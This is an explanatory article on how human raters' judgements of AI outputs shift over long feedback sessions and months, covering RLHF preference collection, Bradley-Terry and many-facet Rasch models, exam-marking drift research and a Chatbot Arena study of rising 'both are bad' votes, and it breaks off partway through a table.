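# How human raters' judgements of AI outputs change over long feedback sessions

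## How people's judgements of AI outputs are collected

Companies and researchers who build large language models ask people to read and judge the models' outputs. These raters may be contractors, crowd workers or volunteers, and they are usually paid. Developers use the judgements to compare models and to train them, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model to produce outputs that people would judge favourably. A single rater may give hundreds of judgements in a row and thousands over a project. A rater's judgement of an output may therefore depend partly on how many hours into a session or weeks into a project the rater sees it, and on how good the previous output was.

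Where software can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and programming, developers can now reward a model for being right without a human rater. But Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, point out that software cannot check whether a story is engaging, and that the leading laboratories were still hiring specialists to judge outputs. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relays a report by the news site 404 Media that OpenAI uses human "AI trainers" much as Google uses people to rate search results.

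### From comparisons to a trained model

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), a paper from OpenAI, gives an early full account of the method for language models. The researchers trained models to summarise Reddit posts in three steps. First, they drew several summaries of the same post from their models and had raters pick the better of two. Each recorded choice is called a preference label. Next, they trained a reward model, a second model that takes a post and a summary and returns one number, so that its numbers predicted the raters' choices. Finally, they trained the summarising model to produce summaries that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point, because the reward model's scores are unreliable for text unlike its training data. The cycle can then be repeated with fresh outputs.

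Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same steps to requests of every kind and produced InstructGPT. To gather labels faster, they had about 40 contractors rank four to nine outputs per prompt. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, and pairs from the same ranking were so closely correlated that the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled them together. The team therefore treated each ranking as one unit. Any mood or standard a rater brought to a prompt with nine outputs affected all 36 labels.

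In the last step, the reward model scores the outputs in place of human raters. The InstructGPT team ran this step on 31,000 prompts without any human labels. Any habit the reward model has learned from the raters therefore affects the trained model without a human checking the outputs.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

Reward models of this kind rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each output a quality score, q, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

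P(A preferred to B) = σ(q_A − q_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If output A has a score of 2 and output B has a score of 1, the difference is 1. σ(1) is about 0.73, so raters should choose A about 73 times in 100. They should choose A 50 times in 100 if the scores are equal, and about 95 times in 100 if A's score is 3 higher.

Training the reward model works in the opposite direction, from choices to scores. Each label adds a penalty of −log σ(q_chosen − q_rejected), and training adjusts the scores to make the total penalty small. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if a rater picks A and 1.31 if a rater picks B. If raters pick B often enough, training will move the two scores closer together. The penalty depends only on the difference between scores, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same predictions as 2 and 1. Ouyang and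 colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point themselves, and they set it so that human-written answers scored 0 on average.

### What raters see and what they record

The alternative to a preference label is an absolute rating, such as a mark from 1 to 5, which a rater gives to a single output by judging it against a standard they have in mind. Some developers train reward models to predict these ratings directly. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert says that most developers train on comparisons and keep ratings as supplementary data.

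Ratings and comparisons mostly agree. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters scored two answers for helpfulness and other qualities, then said which they preferred and how strongly. The difference in helpfulness scores correlated with the preference at 0.90. Since raters gave their preference straight after the scores, some of that agreement may only come from people staying consistent with themselves. But 45.5% of pairs with equal scores still showed a consistent preference for one answer, because comparisons pick up differences that a five-point scale is too coarse to record.

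Tasks also differ in how much the rater takes part in the conversation. In the HelpSteer3 data, the rater reads an existing exchange and judges only the last reply. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic had crowd workers hold the conversation themselves. At each turn, the worker saw two replies, chose one, and continued from it. A typical conversation included about four comparisons, and later comparisons were not independent of earlier ones because each chosen reply became part of the context for the next.

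Collection methods also differ in whether the rater knows which model wrote each reply. In blind rating, as in Anthropic's interface, the two replies are shown without model names. A person who presses a thumbs-up button in a chat product knows the product and may have used it for months. In side-by-side tests inside ChatGPT, users know the product but cannot tell which version wrote each answer. Raters can build up opinions about a model most easily when they can see its name, though a rater who has read a thousand blind answers may well start to recognise a style.

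### The rating job

How many judgements a rater makes in an hour depends heavily on the task. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web. Raters had to check each claim in two answers against its references, and each comparison took about ten minutes, or six an hour. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a preference pair took between ten seconds and five minutes, or 12 to 360 an hour.

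The load on individuals is just as uneven. Five of WebGPT's 56 contractors supplied about half of its data. If that share also held for the project's 21,548 comparisons, the five made roughly 2,150 each, which would have taken each of them about 360 hours. At one stage of the Anthropic project, about 20 people had produced around 80% of the data. More than 6,400 people worked on HelpSteer3's 40,476 samples, with three to five people per sample. That averages roughly 20 to 30 judgements per person, though some people may have made many more. Survey respondents in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) each judged 20 sets of answers. An effect that develops only over hundreds of items could be large in the first two projects and almost absent from the last.

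Raters' pay ranges from $8.23 an hour for judging answers about long videos in *PlaylistEval* (2026) to the $100 to $150 an hour that specialists recruited through a data company typically earned for judging legal work in *JudgmentBench* (2026). *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) paid about $15 an hour. How raters are paid may matter more than how much. Nakano and colleagues paid WebGPT's contractors by the hour. Bai and colleagues used both hourly and per-task pay, and found that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays per task, produced data much faster than those on Upwork, where hourly pay is easy to arrange. Raters paid per task earn more by hurrying and have a reason to keep going when tired. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union and advocacy report on data workers in the United States, lists time pressure, unpaid training and unclear evaluation metrics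 among the workers' complaints, though data work covers much more than preference labelling. Even among WebGPT's contractors, most of whom enjoyed the job, a significant minority called it repetitive.

Projects check their raters in several ways. WebGPT candidates did a paid trial of a few hours, and the researchers did about 100 of the comparisons themselves and found that raters agreed with them 74% of the time. *PlaylistEval* mixed in 10% trivial questions and threw out the work of anyone who failed one. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), at least two people reviewed every annotation, and the vendor removed raters who kept disagreeing with the rest. These checks catch carelessness or eccentricity, but none of them compares a rater's early judgements with the same rater's later ones that day.

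### A judgement in four parts

All this rests on an assumption that developers seldom state. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, call it a stable target. Under this assumption, raters have a fixed probability of preferring the first of two outputs for a given prompt, and each label is a noisy sample of that probability. The label then depends on the outputs and not on when somebody judged them. Their paper offers hypotheses and no measurements of raters, but it states the assumption in a testable form. There is already reason to doubt it, because Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often construct a preference on the spot.

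To see what could go wrong, write the impression that an output makes on a rater at time t as

judgement = q − s(t) + h + ε

| Term | Meaning | Effects that belong to it |
|---|---|---|
| q | Quality of the output | None; this is what developers want to measure |
| s(t) | Severity: how high a standard the rater applies at time t | Severity drift; growing trust, if it lowers the standard for one model |
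| h | Pull of earlier items | Assimilation towards the previous item or contrast away from it; anchoring on a first example; memory of striking or recent outputs |
| ε | Random error | Slips and lapses, which may multiply with fatigue |

The Bradley-Terry formula includes only the first term, q, and the last, the random error. If the difference between the two random errors follows the bell-shaped logistic distribution, the probability that the rater prefers A is σ(q_A − q_B). Treating the target as stable means assuming that s and h can be ignored.

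The claim is partly right for severity. A rater who compares A with B in one sitting applies the same s to both, so s cancels out of the difference. It may not cancel between absolute ratings given at different times. For example, a rater might mark an answer worth 3.6 in the morning with a severity of 0, and a better answer worth 3.9 in the afternoon with a severity of 0.5. The marks would be 3.6 and 3.4, which puts the answers in the wrong order. A side-by-side comparison would have preserved the better answer's lead of 0.3.

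Severity can still affect preference data in other ways. Wang and colleagues let HelpSteer3 raters declare that neither response was valid, and deleted any sample where even one rater did so. That option is an absolute rating inside a comparison task, and a severe rater will use it more. Severity also doesn't cancel out if a rater's standard changes for only one kind of answer, such as long ones or those with a familiar model's style. Similarly, h doesn't cancel out if the previous item resembles A more than B.

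Fatigue can belong in more than one row of the table. It probably makes choices more erratic, which adds to ε. But if tired raters fall back on the same shortcut, such as picking the longer answer, the error becomes systematic.

### Three timescales

Raters' judgements can change over three timescales. Assimilation and contrast operate from one item to the next. Fatigue develops over a session (a stretch of rating without a long break) or a shift (all of one day's sessions), as does any drift in severity that a night's sleep undoes. Over weeks or months, raters gain experience, get used to better models, or leave and are replaced.

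Raters who work for the same length of time can also judge very different numbers of items. The next item arrives after ten minutes in the WebGPT job and after as little as ten seconds in the Skywork one. In three hours, a WebGPT rater would make 18 comparisons, while a Skywork rater working at the fastest pace would make more than a thousand. Laboratory findings about judgements made seconds apart may therefore be of little use for understanding WebGPT's raters.

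Changes in raters' judgements on one timescale are easily mistaken for changes on another. If raters' marks fall over a month, their standards may have risen week by week, or their standards may start at the same place every morning while a deadline has lengthened the working day, so that more marks are given in the final hours, when raters are tired. A chart by calendar date would look the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires a record of who judged what and when they rested. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk observe that preference datasets often have timestamps but usually lack information on breaks and workload, and do not reliably identify the rater.

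Laboratories' reports on their own raters mostly concern change over the longest timescale. Stiennon and colleagues checked for "labeler drift", a gradual shift in the criteria raters use. In most batches they included comparisons between an unchanging early model and the human-written summaries, and tracked how often raters preferred one to the other. The rate stayed roughly constant. This suggests that hired, trained, hourly paid raters showed little drift from batch to batch, but a figure pooled over a whole batch cannot show what happened within a session. Bai and colleagues found that their models' scores were closer together than in an earlier test. They suggested that workers' expectations might have changed, since by then the workers had been dealing mostly with better models. Other possible causes they named included a different way of generating the outputs and a different mix of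 workers, and they could not separate the three.

### Error that averages out and error that does not

If raters err independently, some too high and others too low, averaging their labels reduces the error. With n raters, the typical error of the mean is one rater's typical error divided by √n. Stiennon and colleagues found that single raters agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority verdict of three raters agreed 77% of the time. The researchers still usually bought one label per comparison and spent the money on more comparisons, relying on the reward model to average out errors across similar items.

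Averaging many marks reduces random error but not an error that all the raters share. If each mark has a random error of 1 point and every rater has become 0.3 points harsher by the afternoon, averaging a hundred afternoon marks reduces the random error to 0.1 points but leaves the 0.3-point shift unchanged. Averaging a million would not remove it either. Raters can share an error without influencing one another if the same conditions affect them in the same way. Something similar may explain a difference between the vendors that supplied HelpSteer3. Raters from Scale AI tended to call one answer clearly better, while those from Translated, who judged the non-English material, more often hedged. Wang and colleagues suspect a difference in training, though they allow that the prompts may have been easier.

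Common quality filters don't correct errors that raters share, and can make them worse. In the *HelpSteer2-Preference* data, raw agreement between raters was 0.489, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After Wang and colleagues kept only the three closest judgements of each item and dropped items on which even those three differed widely, agreement rose to 0.843. If four of an item's five raters had grown harsher over a long day, the same rule would discard the judgement of the fifth, whose standard had not changed.

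## Drift in how severe a rater is

Severity drift is a change over time in how harshly one rater judges. A rater who passes an answer on Monday and fails an equally good one on Thursday has become harsher, so the result depends on the day as well as the answer. Most of what researchers know about drift comes from exam marking. Examining boards have long faced a problem similar to that of AI developers, because they need many raters to mark thousands of essay answers without an answer key.

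Drift is a change in a rater's severity over time, whereas some raters are consistently harsher than others. Eckes (2005), who analysed a test of German as a foreign language, found that raters differed strongly in severity but were fairly consistent in their overall ratings. Drift also differs from falling accuracy, in which a rater's marks scatter more widely around the right value while their average stays the same. Suppose every answer in a batch deserves 3 out of 5. A consistently harsh rater might average 2.5 all day, while a drifting rater might average 3 in the morning and 2.5 by evening. A rater who is losing accuracy might average 3 all day, but with marks between 2 and 4 in the morning and between 1 and 5 in the evening.

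Constant harshness, drift and random scatter need different remedies. If an analyst knows that a rater always marks half a point too low, they can add half a point to each of that rater's marks. If the rater's severity drifts, the analyst needs a new correction for each period. No correction removes random scatter, which shrinks only when more people mark the same answers.

Researchers also use the word "drift" for changes over very different lengths of time. Quellmalz (1980), in *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process*, used it only for a rater's gradual departure from shared criteria within one scoring session, and called differences between sessions "scale instability". Park (2011), in *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, used it for changes from one administration of a test to the next.

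### Types of drift

The most widely used list of types of rater drift comes from Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001), in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*. DRIFT covers any change over time in how a rater marks, including changes in severity.

Primacy and recency are changes in severity. In primacy, the rater's standard is out of line at the start of the rating period, while in recency it shifts late in the period. In the DRIFT list, "recency" refers only to when the shift happens, unlike the "recency effect" in psychology, which is the extra weight that people give to whatever they saw last.

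Differential centrality and extremism are changes in how much of the scale a rater uses. A rater who gives many 1s and 5s in the first hour but almost only 2s, 3s and 4s in the third has moved towards centrality. That rater has become harsher on the best answers and more lenient on the worst, so the average mark may not change. If the answers came from two AI models, the gap between the models would appear to shrink.

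Practice and fatigue are changes in accuracy: marks get closer to the right value as the rater learns the job, or further from it as the rater tires. "Fatigue" here is a label for a pattern in the marks. Nobody has measured how tired the rater is, and boredom could produce the same pattern. (Experiments that vary the length of a shift are a better guide to tiredness itself.)

Wolfe and colleagues tested their detection methods on simulated marks, where they knew which raters were drifting. The methods detected moderate or large primacy, recency, centrality and extremism effects reasonably well. They did much worse on practice and fatigue, where they caught more than half of affected raters only when the effects were very large. False alarms stayed near the expected rate throughout. Park reports that Harik and colleagues thought the simulations unrealistic because each contained only one pattern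 of drift. A real rater may grow harsher and less accurate at the same time.

### The many-facet Rasch model

A rater's low average mark could mean that the rater is harsh or that the essays were weak. Exam researchers mostly separate the two with the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022) describes the model's main versions, which are easiest to follow for a rating with two outcomes, pass and fail.

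The starting point has no raters in it. An examinee has an ability, θ, and a test item has a difficulty, β_item:

P(pass) = σ(θ − β_item)

Here σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry formula, but its input is the difference between an ability and a difficulty instead of between two outputs. An examinee whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing.

A human rater adds another obstacle. A severe rater makes every item harder to pass, so severity is subtracted in the same way as difficulty:

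P(pass) = σ(θ − β_item − β_rater)

This version assumes that each rater's severity is fixed. The simplest way to allow for drift is to add a term for the period in which the marking took place, which may be an hour, a session or a day:

P(pass) = σ(θ − β_item − β_rater − β_time)

The time term picks up a change that all the raters share. It misses changes that cancel out. If one rater becomes 0.4 harsher on Thursday and another becomes 0.4 more lenient, β_time for Thursday is zero, although both have drifted. The next version therefore gives each rater a separate severity in each period:

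P(pass) = σ(θ − β_item − β_rater,time)

Hoskens and Wilson (2001) let each rater's severity in each period also vary from item to item, which would reveal a rater who had become harsher on only one item.

Suppose a rater decides whether an AI model's answers are acceptable, and ability minus difficulty is 0.5. If the rater's severity is 0, the chance of approval is σ(0.5), or 62%. If severity falls to −0.4 some weeks later, the total becomes 0.5 − (−0.4) = 0.9, and the chance of approval rises to σ(0.9), or 71%. The rater will approve about 90 more answers in every thousand, though the model has not changed. Drift matters less for answers far from the borderline. If ability minus difficulty were 3, the same fall in severity would raise approval only from 95% to 97%.

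Exam marks usually have more than two levels. The full model then applies the same reasoning to each step up the scale:

ln(P(mark k) / P(mark k−1)) = D × (θ − β_item − β_rater,time − d_k)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of getting mark k rather than the mark below it. The new term d_k is the difficulty of that step, since going from 4 to 5 may be harder than going from 2 to 3. D is a scaling constant, which was 1 in the worked example. Uto sets it to 1.7, which makes the curve almost match the normal distribution.

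All of these models need overlap between raters. If each essay has only one rater, there is no way to work out whether a low mark comes from a weak essay or a harsh rater. More detailed models also need far more data. With ten raters, the basic model estimates ten severities. A model that estimates a separate severity for each rater on each of four days has forty, each based on only a quarter as many marks.

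### Linking each day's severity to the day before

The version with a separate severity for each rater and period treats a rater's severity on Tuesday as unrelated to that rater's severity on Monday. Few people behave like that. Uto's model instead starts from Monday's value and allows some movement:

β_rater,t ~ Normal(β_rater,t−1, σ_r)

A rater's severity today is probably close to yesterday's, and σ_r is the typical size of the daily change. (Each rater has their own σ_r, which is not the function σ used above.) A rater with a σ_r of 0.1 will usually move by less than 0.1 in a day and seldom by more than 0.2. The model estimates σ_r for every rater, starting from the assumption that most raters drift little. At Uto's preferred setting, that assumption puts half of all raters below about 0.14 before any marks are used.

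Uto first tested the model on simulated marks, with 60% of the raters fairly stable and 40% drifting strongly. When every rater marked every essay, linking the days reduced the typical error in the severity estimates from 0.24 to 0.17. When only two raters marked each essay, as often happens in real exams, the error fell from 0.40 to 0.28. The error in the estimates of examinees' ability barely fell, from 0.33 to 0.32 with all raters and from 0.57 to 0.55 with two. The comparison also favoured the model, because Uto generated the marks with the same kind of day-to-day dependence that the model assumes. In another simulation, Uto estimated each period separately from sparse data, and the estimates varied between periods even for raters whose true severity was constant, which an analyst could mistake for drift.

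To test the model on real marking, Uto recruited ten raters to mark 134 essays by Japanese university students on a five-point scale. Each rater marked a quarter of the essays a day for four days, in a different random order. Five more raters followed special instructions, and three of them deliberately changed their severity from day to day. The table gives the model's severity estimates for some of the raters. Higher numbers mean harsher marking.

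| Rater | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | σ_r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| 3 | −0.94 | −0.97 | −1.00 | −0.98 | 0.11 |
| 4 | −0.58 | −0.94 | −0.56 | −0.36 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.44 | 0.15 | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| 11, told to grow harsher | −1.19 | −1.06 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| 12, told to grow more lenient | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.19 | −0.03 | 0.33 |
| 13, told to alternate | −0.35 | 0.16 | −0.68 | 0.17 | 0.72 |

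The model recovered how the last three raters had behaved. Uto singles out four of the ten ordinary raters as having drifted. Rater 6 grew more lenient over the first three days, Raters 2 and 8 became harsher after the first day, and Rater 4 moved in both directions. The other six hardly changed. Rater 6's shift of 0.46 was large enough to matter. An essay with even odds of getting the higher of two neighbouring marks on day 1 would have had about a 69% chance on day 3. Yet the average severity of the ten barely changed, from −0.29 on the first day to −0.31 on the last.

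Raters also differed from each other more than they changed over time. On day 1 the harshest and most lenient of the ordinary raters were 1.38 apart, while no ordinary rater moved by more than 0.58 over the four days.

σ_r has a limitation as a summary. It measures how much a rater's severity moves but not in which direction, so Rater 11, who became steadily harsher, has nearly the same value as Rater 13, who went up and down. The two would do different damage to a dataset. Rater 13's changes partly cancel over a week, whereas Rater 11's make everything from the last two days look worse than it was. And Rater 4, who had no instruction to drift, has a slightly higher σ_r than Rater 12, who did.

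### Evidence from exams

In Advanced Placement exams, which American high school students take for college credit, a single rater marks each essay, so raters' work does not normally overlap. Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007), in *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP English Literature and Composition Examination*, created overlap by giving raters copies of the same benchmark essays during the actual marking. A panel of experienced raters had chosen these essays and agreed on their marks. The researchers also recorded when each rater began and finished each packet of essays. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, analysed marks from the 2002 exam. Some raters became significantly more or less accurate as the marking went on, and others changed how they used the points on the scale. Both are types of DRIFT, but neither is a change in severity.

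Congdon and McQueen (2000) followed 16 raters who marked the work of 8,285 elementary school pupils over seven days, and estimated the raters' severity by fitting the Rasch model separately for each day. According to Park, the study found that the same rater's severity differed significantly from day to day. Zupanc and Štrumbelj (2018), in *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability*, put the daily differences at 0.14 of a mark, or about a quarter of a standard deviation for an average pupil. That is small for one pupil, but it could easily reverse the order of two AI models whose average ratings are close.

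Other studies of a few days' marking disagree. Zupanc and Štrumbelj report that Leckie and Baird (2011) found no severity drift, in a study where the most lenient raters gave almost 4 points more than the harshest on a 30-point scale. Leckie and Baird did find that individual raters' accuracy varied over time. Hoskens and Wilson found that raters on California's Golden State Examination drifted towards the average. Some of that drift could be illusory, since a rater who looks extreme in the first period partly by chance will tend to look less extreme in the next. *Marking consistency over time* (2002) found drift towards harsher marking that was statistically significant but too small to matter in practice.

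#### Within a single session

Some of the best evidence on shorter periods comes from medical schools. In an objective structured clinical exam, students move between stations, doing a short task at each, such as examining a patient, while an examiner at the station marks one student after another. McLaughlin and colleagues (2009) found that scores rose by 0.88% per station over a ten-station exam, so a student scored 8.8% higher on a station taken last than on the same station taken first. Hope and Cameron found the opposite at another medical school, where scores were 3.27% lower in the last group than in the first. In both cases the students might have changed, for instance by warming up or becoming tired.

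In *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022) had examiners at Keele University score recorded student performances in between live ones. Some examiners saw a given recording among their first eight performances, and others saw it later. On a scale from 6 to 27, the recordings averaged 19.9 when examiners saw them early and 18.6 when they saw them late, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The recordings did not change, so the examiners must have become harsher. Almost a quarter of all the performances in the exam were within 1.3 points of the pass mark, so a shift of that size could have changed whether they passed.

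This result calls for caution because the scores came from 38 examiners at one medical school, who knew when they were watching a recording. When Yeates and colleagues analysed all the scores from the exam together, live and recorded, they found a weaker trend in the same direction, 0.06 points per performance, which could have been due to chance. They think differences between the live students may have obscured the effect. Even so, the study is rare in that the researchers held the performance fixed and changed only when the examiner saw it.

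#### Over months and years

A rater's severity becomes harder to predict over longer periods. McKinley and Boulet (2004) selected clinical skills raters who seemed stable and followed them for three months, and some drifted significantly. Harik and colleagues (2009), who also studied a clinical skills exam, asked how long an estimate of a rater's severity stays useful. According to Park, they found that correcting marks with an estimate from the same period, or from one to two months away, gave appropriate results. After as little as five to six months, the correction was ineffective and could even make the marks worse.

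In the largest dataset, which covers five years, Zupanc and Štrumbelj analysed 38,910 essays from Slovenia's national school-leaving exam, which 221 trained teachers had marked on a 50-point scale. The correlation between a teacher's severity in one year and in another ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. Of the teachers, 44 were more lenient than average in every year they marked, and 51 were harsher in every year. Severity was therefore partly a lasting trait, but a weak predictor of the next year's marking. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020), which covers a national writing exam from 2002 to 2014, concluded however that individual raters' characteristics were not stable, and that predicting them from one year to the next was difficult but not impossible.

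Zupanc and Štrumbelj also report that the teachers as a group did not drift, but their method could hardly have detected such drift because their model sets the average bias of all raters in each year to zero. If every teacher had become two points harsher in 2013, the model would have treated the essays as two points worse. However, the average mark stayed between 29.9 and 30.6 over the five years, which makes a large shift unlikely unless a change in the quality of the essays offset it.

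Detecting a shift shared by all raters requires holding the work constant. In large American testing programmes, raters commonly re-mark a set of answers from an earlier year, and the programme compares the new marks with the old ones. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) describes this practice, called trend scoring. A related method uses answers that experts have already marked. According to the testing company Measurement Inc., Corey Palermo, Michael Bunch and Kirk Ridge used such answers to track marking in a multi-state school test from 2016 to 2018. Severity was stable in mathematics, but in English raters became harsher on some aspects of essay writing and more lenient on others, with little effect on pupils' results.

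#### Direction and importance

Raters in these studies did not all drift in the same direction. Some exam raters became harsher, some became more lenient, some moved closer to the average, and some did none of these. There is also no single figure for how many raters drift, because researchers use different thresholds and lengths of time. Uto's count of four in ten comes from one small experiment. The safest conclusion is that some trained raters drift in most settings, usually by less than raters differ from each other at the start.

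Drift in severity may do less harm than poor accuracy. In Park's simulations, changes in severity had very little effect on how well a statistical model sorted essays into the right categories, while changes in raters' ability to tell good essays from bad ones had a larger effect. This is probably partly because Park's model estimates each rater's standards and adjusts for them, which averaging the raw marks would not do. Still, Zupanc and Štrumbelj, using a different approach, also found that random error accounted for most of the damage to Slovenian grades, and raters' lasting harshness or leniency for much less.

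### From exam marking to AI outputs

The Rasch model can describe absolute ratings of AI outputs with little change. The AI model replaces the examinee, the prompt replaces the test item, and the rater's role stays the same. But developers often collect only one label per item, as OpenAI did for most of its summarisation data, which leaves too little overlap to estimate each rater's severity. To estimate it, they would have to give some outputs to several raters at different times. Preference labels mostly avoid this problem because a rater's general severity cancels out when two outputs are compared.

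Exam studies can't show how much raters of AI outputs drift, because exam raters work under controls that many AI projects lack. ACT's *CRASE Essay Scoring Model Performance* (2023), a report on software that learns to mark essays from human marks, lists the usual controls: training, a qualifying test, regular checks with pre-marked papers to catch drift, and monitoring by experts. ACT warns that without them the marks become noisier and a reliable scoring model is harder to train. A reward model learns from human judgements in much the same way. Raters without a detailed rubric have less to keep their standards steady, so they may well drift more than exam raters do.

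Training does not fully solve the problem, however. *"On the same page"?* (2017) tested whether telling family doctors how severely they marked medical students would reduce the differences between examiners, and found no evidence that it did. The examiners could not estimate their own severity accurately, and their estimates became less accurate after the feedback. A developer who asks raters whether they have become stricter therefore has little reason to trust the answers.

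Exam answers are about equally good from one day to the next, especially when raters see them in random order, whereas AI outputs get better as the models improve. If a rater's marks stay level for six months while the outputs improve, the rater has become harsher, but a chart of the marks won't show it. People who rate AI outputs also have a plausible reason to become harsher that exam raters mostly lack. They see better answers every month and may come to expect them, as Bai and colleagues suspected of their own crowd workers.

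When raters drift in different directions, as Uto's did, averaging over more of them reduces the error. If each rater's severity typically shifts by 0.4, independently of the others, the average of a hundred raters doing equal shares of the work typically shifts by 0.04, while the average of five shifts by about 0.18. Five contractors supplied half of the WebGPT data, so one person's drift could have affected a tenth of it. On a public website that collects votes from large numbers of volunteers, such as Chatbot Arena, one voter's drift has little effect, but a change in expectations shared by most voters could still shift the results.

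## Harsher verdicts on unchanged models in Chatbot Arena

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found that voters on Chatbot Arena rejected the answers of unchanged models more and more often between May 2023 and August 2024. The study covers 1,260,967 votes and is probably the most direct evidence available that people's standards for AI outputs rise over time.

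On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two anonymous models chosen by the site. The visitor picks a winner, declares a tie or presses a button marked "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked for comparisons because so many different people would be unlikely to apply one scoring rubric consistently. But a "both are bad" vote is an absolute rating, like the HelpSteer3 option to declare neither response valid. The site therefore collected both comparisons and absolute ratings from the same people for more than a year.

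### Comparing each pair with itself

Across the whole site, the share of "both are bad" votes hardly changed, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. Over the same period, the models improved enough that one drawn from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one drawn from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. If voters' standards had stayed the same, that share should have fallen.

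To look for a change in the voters, Chen and colleagues kept only the votes on pairs of models that stayed the same. They counted 33 dated versions that companies publish as fixed, such as gpt-4-0314, and 73 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They left out 23 names, such as gemini-pro, behind which a company could substitute a newer model. This gave them 2,231 pairs, to which they fitted an equation:

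P(both are bad) = α_pair + β × months

Each pair of models has its own α, which is high for two weak models and low for two strong ones. This means β measures only how verdicts on the same two models change from month to month, and the arrival of better models on the site cannot affect it. Since the models' weights stay the same, a β above zero must come from a change in the voters, their prompts, the way companies run the models, or the website.

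Chen and colleagues describe a single verdict with a threshold, r, which is the lowest quality a voter will accept:

both are bad if max(q_A, q_B) < r

Suppose answer A has a quality of 3.2 and answer B 2.8. A voter with a threshold of 3 will choose A. If the threshold rises to 3.5, the same voter will reject both but still think A is better. Raising the threshold, r, has the same effect as raising the severity, s, in the earlier formulas. Voters may also reject more answers because they read more closely and notice more flaws, which lowers q. Researchers cannot distinguish a higher threshold from closer reading using the votes, and Chen and colleagues call a voter who changes in either way "pickier".

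### More rejections, but the same winners

The table gives the average change per month, in percentage points, for votes on the same pair of models.

| Outcome | May 2023 to August 2024 | January to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| One answer wins | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model's share of the votes with a winner | +0.13 | 0.00 |

On average, 17.1% of votes were "both are bad". A rise of 1.71 points a month would more than double that share in a year.

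The increase is also visible without any equation. Voters judged fourteen of the pairs at least 50 times in each of two periods, May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The rejection rate rose for all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. This corresponds to a rise in severity of about 0.5 in the pass-or-fail formula from exam marking, with the pair of answers in place of the examinee.

These fourteen pairs matter because voters judged most pairs for only a short time. Half of the votes went to pairs judged over about two months or less, and 92% of the votes date from 2024. The trend over the full fifteen months therefore combines many short, overlapping records. For the few pairs with at least six months of votes, the rise was 1.10 points a month.

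The extra rejections replaced votes for a winner and left ties unchanged. When voters did pick a winner, they chose the model with the higher overall rating about two-thirds of the time. Over the 7.4 months of data from 2024, that share was flat (95% interval for the total change, −1.9 to 1.9 points), while rejections rose by about 14 points. The share was less stable in the 2023 data. It fell as much as 9.4 points below its May level in the early months, when there were few votes, and from December it stayed 4 to 6 points below. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives separate evidence that comparisons were stable. In Arena pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, the margins by which one model led the other in early and later votes had a rank correlation of 0.93 and did not shrink over time.

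### Regular voters and newcomers

Chen and colleagues compared voters with themselves, because verdicts could become harsher without anyone changing their mind if sceptics in 2024 replaced the enthusiasts who voted in 2023. Among the 24,508 voters whose votes spanned at least a month, rejections of the same pairs rose by 1.90 points a month. Among voters who judged the very same pair more than a month apart, rejections rose by 2.30 points a month, though that estimate uses only 11,642 votes and is much less precise.

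Voters who arrived later were also harsher in their first recorded vote, before they could have learned to be strict by voting on the site. The chance of a rejection in that vote was 1.25 percentage points higher for each month later that the voter arrived.

The weak point in both results is how the site identifies voters. The log identifies them only by a scrambled code derived from their IP address, which belongs to a device or network. If fussier colleagues took over from an office's early users, they would look like one voter growing harsher. A regular voter whose address changed would look like an unusually harsh newcomer. Neither mistake could create a trend if individuals and the mix of voters both stayed the same, but they make it hard to say how much of the rise came from individuals changing.

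### Prompts, servers and the website

Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on many subsets of the votes to test explanations that do not involve the voters' standards.

| Votes included | Average share of "both are bad" (%) | Rise per month (points) |
|---|---|---|
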